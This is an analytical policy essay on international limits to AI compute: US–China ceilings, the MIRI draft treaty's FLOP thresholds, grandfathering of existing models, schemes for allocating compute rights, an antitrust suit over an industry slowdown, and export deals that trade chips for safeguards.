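While the United States is paused, the time China needs to catch up depends on how much compute China has, not on the ratio between the two countries' compute. The United States therefore has 16 months to respond to Chinese cheating under either a freeze or an equal ceiling at the Chinese level. The ceiling at the Chinese level also gives China about three times as long to respond to American cheating as a freeze does. An equal ceiling at the American level means neither country has to scrap anything, but it leaves the United States only five months to respond and gives China no more time than a freeze.

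Low ceilings make hidden chips more important. A secret stock of 50 units would add half to a Chinese ceiling of 100 but only 5 percent to a ceiling of 1,000. Even so, it would only shorten the 16-month window to 13 months, still much longer than the window under the high ceiling. The bigger problem with the low ceiling is that the United States would have to give up 900 units to get a window that a freeze would provide without any cuts.

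### Why either side might refuse

A freeze would give Washington a good deal of time, but China would have to accept a permanent tenfold disadvantage. The Plan A essay doubts that China would see the need to accept one. China already leads in batteries, industrial robots, power plants and many other technologies, and may expect to catch up in AI too. It is short of chips, but not of electricity. Fortune reported that China adds more electricity demand each year than Germany's entire consumption, and that it has ample spare capacity for data centres.

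The plan's author replied that the side falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal. The Cold War record fits this if "falling behind" means losing ground. The Soviet Union was behind but gaining when it refused a freeze in 1964, while the United States was losing ground when it signed one in 1972. China's answer would therefore depend on whether it expected the American lead to shrink to three to one or grow to 17 to one. Strict export controls might make Beijing more willing to accept a ratio, but they would also give it reason to see the ratio as imposed.

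China's consent would also have to last. Japan accepted an inferior ratio in 1922 and withdrew from the treaty after it came to regard the ratio as a humiliation. A compute treaty could reduce the risk of a similar withdrawal by letting China's share rise on a schedule, for example from a tenth to a fifth of the American ceiling. With the American ceiling at 1,000, that rise would shorten the window in the table from 16 months to about 11, so the schedule would have to depend on better monitoring.

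Many Americans want to keep the lead or widen it. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on compute so that democracies can lock in their advantage over China. Rhodium Group describes the argument that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also makes any American slowdown conditional on reciprocal Chinese restraint.

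Parrack disagrees that slowing down would endanger the American position, and sees the main American advantage as compute rather than the few months' lead in models. Even if the models became equal, the United States could run about nine times as many AI systems. This is a strong argument for slowing research while keeping the chips. It does not support equal ceilings, because the United States would be giving up the advantage that lets it slow down safely.

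Washington could instead offer China some of the benefits of American compute without transferring ownership. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Chinese firms rent more compute from large American cloud companies, and the gap in available compute narrows from 7:1 in 2027 to between 5:1 and 3:1 by 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others favour keeping China dependent on American chips, partly for the leverage this provides, but that leverage gives Beijing a reason to refuse. Beijing's restrictions on H200s suggest that it would rather have fewer chips for now than depend on a supplier that can cut it off. A promise of shared benefits would be more convincing if neither government could withdraw it alone.

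### Objections to any agreement

Other critics oppose such limits at any ratio. The R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, has argued that hostile governments would evade global controls on AI and that enforcing such controls would require intolerable surveillance.

The smuggling that Nanos and colleagues describe supports the first point. But China never agreed to American export controls, and no international inspectors check its data centres. A treaty would change both. Gan's model also suggests that inspectors could deter cheating without catching every violation. However, when the chance of detection is 32 percent, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 percent of the time. That may be tolerable if cheating brings a modest advantage, but not if one success could be catastrophic.

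The surveillance objection applies strongly to Plan A, which would give governments access to most of what people ask AI systems to do. Its author said the plan would still work even if much more of this use were private. A ceiling on the number of chips would be less intrusive, since inspectors would have to find and count the chips but not read the data they processed. Limits on research compute would require more access than a chip ceiling.

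The National Institute for Public Policy, an American group that favours strong nuclear forces, has argued that rivals keep building nuclear weapons when the United States holds back. If China behaved the same way with compute, an American pause would give it time to catch up. This is a good reason not to pause alone, but a weaker argument against a reciprocal limit, since both superpowers retired older weapons to stay within SALT II. However, SALT II did not require the Soviet Union to accept a limit far below its plans, so it does not show that China would obey one.

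### What the two governments have agreed

Official talks between the United States and China have not covered how to divide AI compute. Before the two leaders met in Washington in September 2026, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to discuss slowing frontier development. They agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that they also planned to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents but made no binding commitments. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

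Xi again promoted cooperation on AI before the Shenzhen summit in November (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). At the summit, he and Trump agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reports mentions a ceiling on chips. The new American restrictions on Chinese access to compute took effect on the day of the meeting.

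## Existing models, leading companies and newcomers under an AI limit

An agreement could limit how much compute anyone may use to train a single model, instead of dividing compute between countries. Researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. One limit would apply to every company in every country, so governments would not have to negotiate a ratio. However, the leading companies already have models trained with far more compute than a low limit would allow, and a newcomer has none.

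### The same threshold for every new model

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while researchers looked for a safe way to build it.

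| Amount of training, in FLOP | New model | Further training of a model that predates the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP of training in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. For training that needs approval, a company would need written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

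Companies passed the upper limit years ago. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025, and there are almost certainly more now.

The draft would not require anyone to delete these models. Their owners could keep running them in monitored facilities and could train them somewhat further. Scher and colleagues explain that developers have already published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many such models, and that nobody can stop people from using them. Inspectors could still prevent large modifications, because those require many chips.

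This reason applies only to models with published weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and could withdraw those models. The draft allows them because Scher and colleagues want to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and because in August 2025 they did not think running existing AI would do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that an agreement signed after companies had trained a dangerous model would also have to control how people used it.

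Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have. But their draft agreement does not scrap any models, whereas the naval powers scrapped dozens of ships. It is closer to the treaty's ten-year pause in building battleships. Unlike ships, model weights do not wear out, so an old model could outperform every legal new one for as long as the agreement lasted.

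Normally a newcomer might catch up through better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a new model limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need methods 2.7 years more advanced to match GPT-4 (3^2.7 ≈ 20), and 4.2 years more advanced to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. But the draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, since otherwise dangerous models could be trained with little compute. If the restriction works, the newcomer may never catch up.

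### What the leading companies would keep

The leaders would also have to give up larger training runs. Belfield thought a run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would be possible by 2030, and the agreement would prohibit it. The leaders might lose more of what they expected to build than a newcomer with no model and little money would. But they would keep their lead and would no longer have to spend billions of dollars on training to defend it.

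Companies with existing models would also keep collecting questions, corrections and examples of failure from users, which they could use for the further training that the draft allows. The limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to each run, so a company might try to improve one model through several runs, although inspectors could refuse to approve them. Inspectors could examine the data for the larger runs but could not pass it on to competitors.

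Skilled staff are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. A newcomer could try to hire some of them, but they could not legally develop better training methods there. The draft also prohibits teaching or publishing the most sensitive research, and inspectors could monitor where former frontier researchers work.

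Revenue may be the most valuable thing the leaders keep, because a company can charge more for a model that newcomers are not allowed to match. Competition among the leaders would limit the price, and so would models with published weights, which anyone with suitable chips could run. A newcomer could also train one of these models further, under the same limit as the original developer. Its lasting disadvantage would then be the gap between the best published model and the best private one. That gap might be only a few months when the agreement was signed, but nobody could close it after that by training a larger model.

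A treaty without the exemption would apply the same limit to everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes such a treaty, which would ban the development, possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI would have to withdraw GPT-4 and everything larger. But governments would also have to find and delete downloaded copies of published models worldwide, which Scher and colleagues consider infeasible.

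*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) instead proposes letting developers exceed a threshold if public auditors are satisfied that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. A newcomer could then catch up if it could pay for both the training and the audits. Belfield expects complying with such rules to cost a small fraction of what development costs. However, as Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, auditors cannot yet certify that a model is safe.

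### Three ways to share a fixed total

A limit on the size of each model does not limit how many chips a company can have. However, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let the American and Chinese governments cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no country could stockpile them and then withdraw. If the cap made chips scarce, someone would have to decide which companies got them, and the draft's article on chip production has no rule for this.

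Suppose regulators allow 1,000 units of compute a year in total. Three established companies, A, B and C, have been using 500, 300 and 200 units, and a newcomer, D, has been using none. The regulators could hand out rights to it in proportion to past use, divide them equally or auction them.

The result of an auction depends on what each company would pay. Let *p* be the price of a unit in millions of dollars, and suppose that A would buy 700 − 100*p* units, B would buy 500 − 100*p*, and C and D would each buy 300 − 100*p*. Total demand is then

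1,800 − 400*p*,

which equals the 1,000 units available when the price is $2 million.

| | Past use | Equal shares | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| B | 300 | 250 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 250 | 100 |
| D (newcomer) | 0 | 250 | 100 |
| Paid to the government | $0 | $0 | $2 billion |

If the companies can resell their rights at $2 million a unit, each company uses the same amount of compute under all three rules. Under past use, D buys 100 units from C for $200 million. Under equal shares, C and D each sell 150 units to the larger companies for $300 million. The rules differ mainly in who gets the $2 billion that the rights are worth. Past use gives it to the established companies, equal shares divide it among all four, and an auction gives it to the public.

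The European Union ran into this problem with its carbon market, which at first gave polluters most permits for free. Power companies raised their prices as though they had paid for the permits and made large windfall profits. Since 2013, most power companies have had to buy their permits at auction.

An auction can still shut out a newcomer if an established company bids to protect its market. In the example, 100 units are worth $250 million to D. Another 100 units would be worth only $150 million to A for its own use, but if D's arrival would cost A $300 million in profits, A would bid up to $450 million for them. Regulators could prevent this by limiting each company's share or reserving some rights for newcomers. Even then, D would have to pay for its compute before it had any customers.

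Equal shares allow a different kind of abuse. If D registered as two companies, there would be five shares of 200 and D would control 400 units. Every genuine newcomer would also reduce the other companies' shares, which would make long projects hard to plan. Allocation by past use gives established companies more certainty, but a newcomer has to buy its rights from a competitor that may not want to sell. With annual auctions, a newcomer could at least bid again each year.

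### A lawsuit over slowing down together

The companies could not safely negotiate such shares among themselves, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. The leading AI companies already face a lawsuit over a much looser arrangement.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September four subscribers sued the companies in federal court in northern California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs hope to represent paying users nationwide and argue that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With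 Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged deal as one the companies made publicly.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs do not object to each company deciding on its own to slow down, or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

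Leaving each company free to slow down on its own does little to solve the problem the employees described, since a company that did so could lose customers to the others. But the plaintiffs have a reasonable concern about who sets the limits. Established companies could choose limits that barely restrict them and keep newcomers out. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to prove that the companies made an agreement, because American courts generally do not treat similar behaviour as enough. Public statements of support are weaker evidence of an agreement than a deal on specific limits would be.

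Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, which makes an exemption less likely. The lawsuit still appeared to be pending in early December, with no reported ruling.

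### Should past investment count?

If governments set the limits themselves, they will have to decide how much protection the leading companies' investments deserve. The companies made those investments when training large models was legal. Destroying their value could seem unfair and might discourage investment in other technologies.

Philosophers have debated a similar claim about the right to emit greenhouse gases. Luc Bovens offers a qualified defence of grandfathering based on John Locke's theory of property, under which people may claim unowned land by working it if they leave enough, and as good, for others. Countries that industrialised when the atmosphere seemed able to absorb the emissions might therefore have some claim to go on emitting more than others. Most philosophers who have written on the subject reject grandfathering, often because it gives the largest shares to those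 that have already emitted the most.

A permanent exemption for existing AI models would violate Locke's condition that appropriation leave enough, and as good, for others. OpenAI used some scarce chips to train GPT-4, but it did not stop anyone else from training a model of the same size. An agreement that exempted GPT-4 and banned new models of that size would stop them. The Lockean argument may justify letting OpenAI recover its investment, but not protecting its lead indefinitely.

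AI companies also have a weaker claim to good faith than early industrialists did. The first factory owners did not know what carbon dioxide would do to the climate. Scher and colleagues quote a 2015 remark by Altman, made the year OpenAI was founded, that superintelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Companies whose leaders held these views had reason to expect restrictions eventually, although they could not have known where a government would set the limit.

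Carl Knight has made a different case for grandfathering emissions, which is that people in countries with high past emissions typically face a greater burden in getting down to a given lower level. The businesses and individuals who rely on existing AI models would likewise suffer if those models disappeared. This is a good reason to keep the models running for a time, but it does not determine who should receive the profits.

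The strongest argument for an exemption is probably political. No agreement can work without the United States, and American companies would fight one that shut down their main products, while companies that might have existed in five years have no one to lobby for them.

But exempting existing models would reward the companies that raced hardest, and the prospect of an exemption could make the race worse. The draft would exempt any model created before the agreement took effect. A company that saw an agreement coming would want to finish the largest model it could before then, which might be the kind of model the agreement was supposed to prevent.

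Sharing compute by past use creates a similar incentive. In the example, if A had used 600 units instead of 500 in the year that determined the shares, its allotment would rise from 500 to 545, and the added compute would be worth $91 million a year. If all three established companies had raised their use by a fifth, their shares would not change, and they would have gained nothing from the extra spending.

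The nuclear treaty avoided a rush by using a cut-off date that had already passed. An AI agreement could do the same by exempting only models finished before negotiations began. Companies would then have to withdraw newer private models, but nobody could recall newer models with published weights. A company might publish a model's weights to prevent its recall.

A temporary exemption would fit the arguments better than a permanent one. The leading companies could, for example, keep their private models running for five years if they sold newcomers access on fair terms. This would protect users and let investors recover some of their money. But it would be harder to negotiate than a permanent exemption, and the companies would have a strong incentive to lobby for an extension as the deadline approached.

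### Chips in exchange for safeguards

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so the more immediate question for them is whether they could still get chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, regulators would normally approve chip sales to countries that joined and refuse sales to countries that did not. Under Belfield's proposal, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues review a further proposal, in which certified states would also restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states.

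Control over chips could give exporters more leverage than control over nuclear technology has. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each dual-use good that the main nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. A state that refused the safeguards would have few other places to buy chips.

States that accepted the limits would have little say in later decisions. Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would be the only initial members of the governing council and could amend the agreement without the other parties' consent. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Members could also sabotage, or as a last resort attack, any project in the world that they believed was aimed at superintelligence. Many governments might join mainly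 because they were afraid to stay out.

The United States briefly adopted its own system of national chip limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy American AI chips with few restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could each buy the equivalent of up to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government could double its cap by agreeing to American security and export-control standards, and companies that met strict security requirements could buy more under separate limits.

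The basic cap was the same for very unequal countries. It allowed one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for about every 11 in Malta. It also divided the European Union, with ten members in the favoured group and seventeen outside it. The European Commission objected, arguing that letting the EU buy advanced chips without limits was in America's own interest.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It complained that the rule would have given dozens of countries second-tier status. The administration turned to individual deals instead, and in November it approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, up to 35,000 each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Such deals favour governments with money and influence in Washington, whereas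 under the caps, though they were crude, poorer countries at least knew how much they could buy.

Other governments have asked for their own computing capacity and a larger role in setting the rules. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali backed a proposed $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. In July the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and for developing countries to have fairer access to the technology. India made "democratizing AI resources" one of the themes of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026.

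Trading chips for safeguards could meet much of the demand for access if poorer countries could afford the chips, but it would not give them a larger role in setting the rules. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so it can act quickly, and they expect any new members to be states with significant power or leverage over AI development. A government that wanted a seat would therefore have a reason to build up its own AI industry first.
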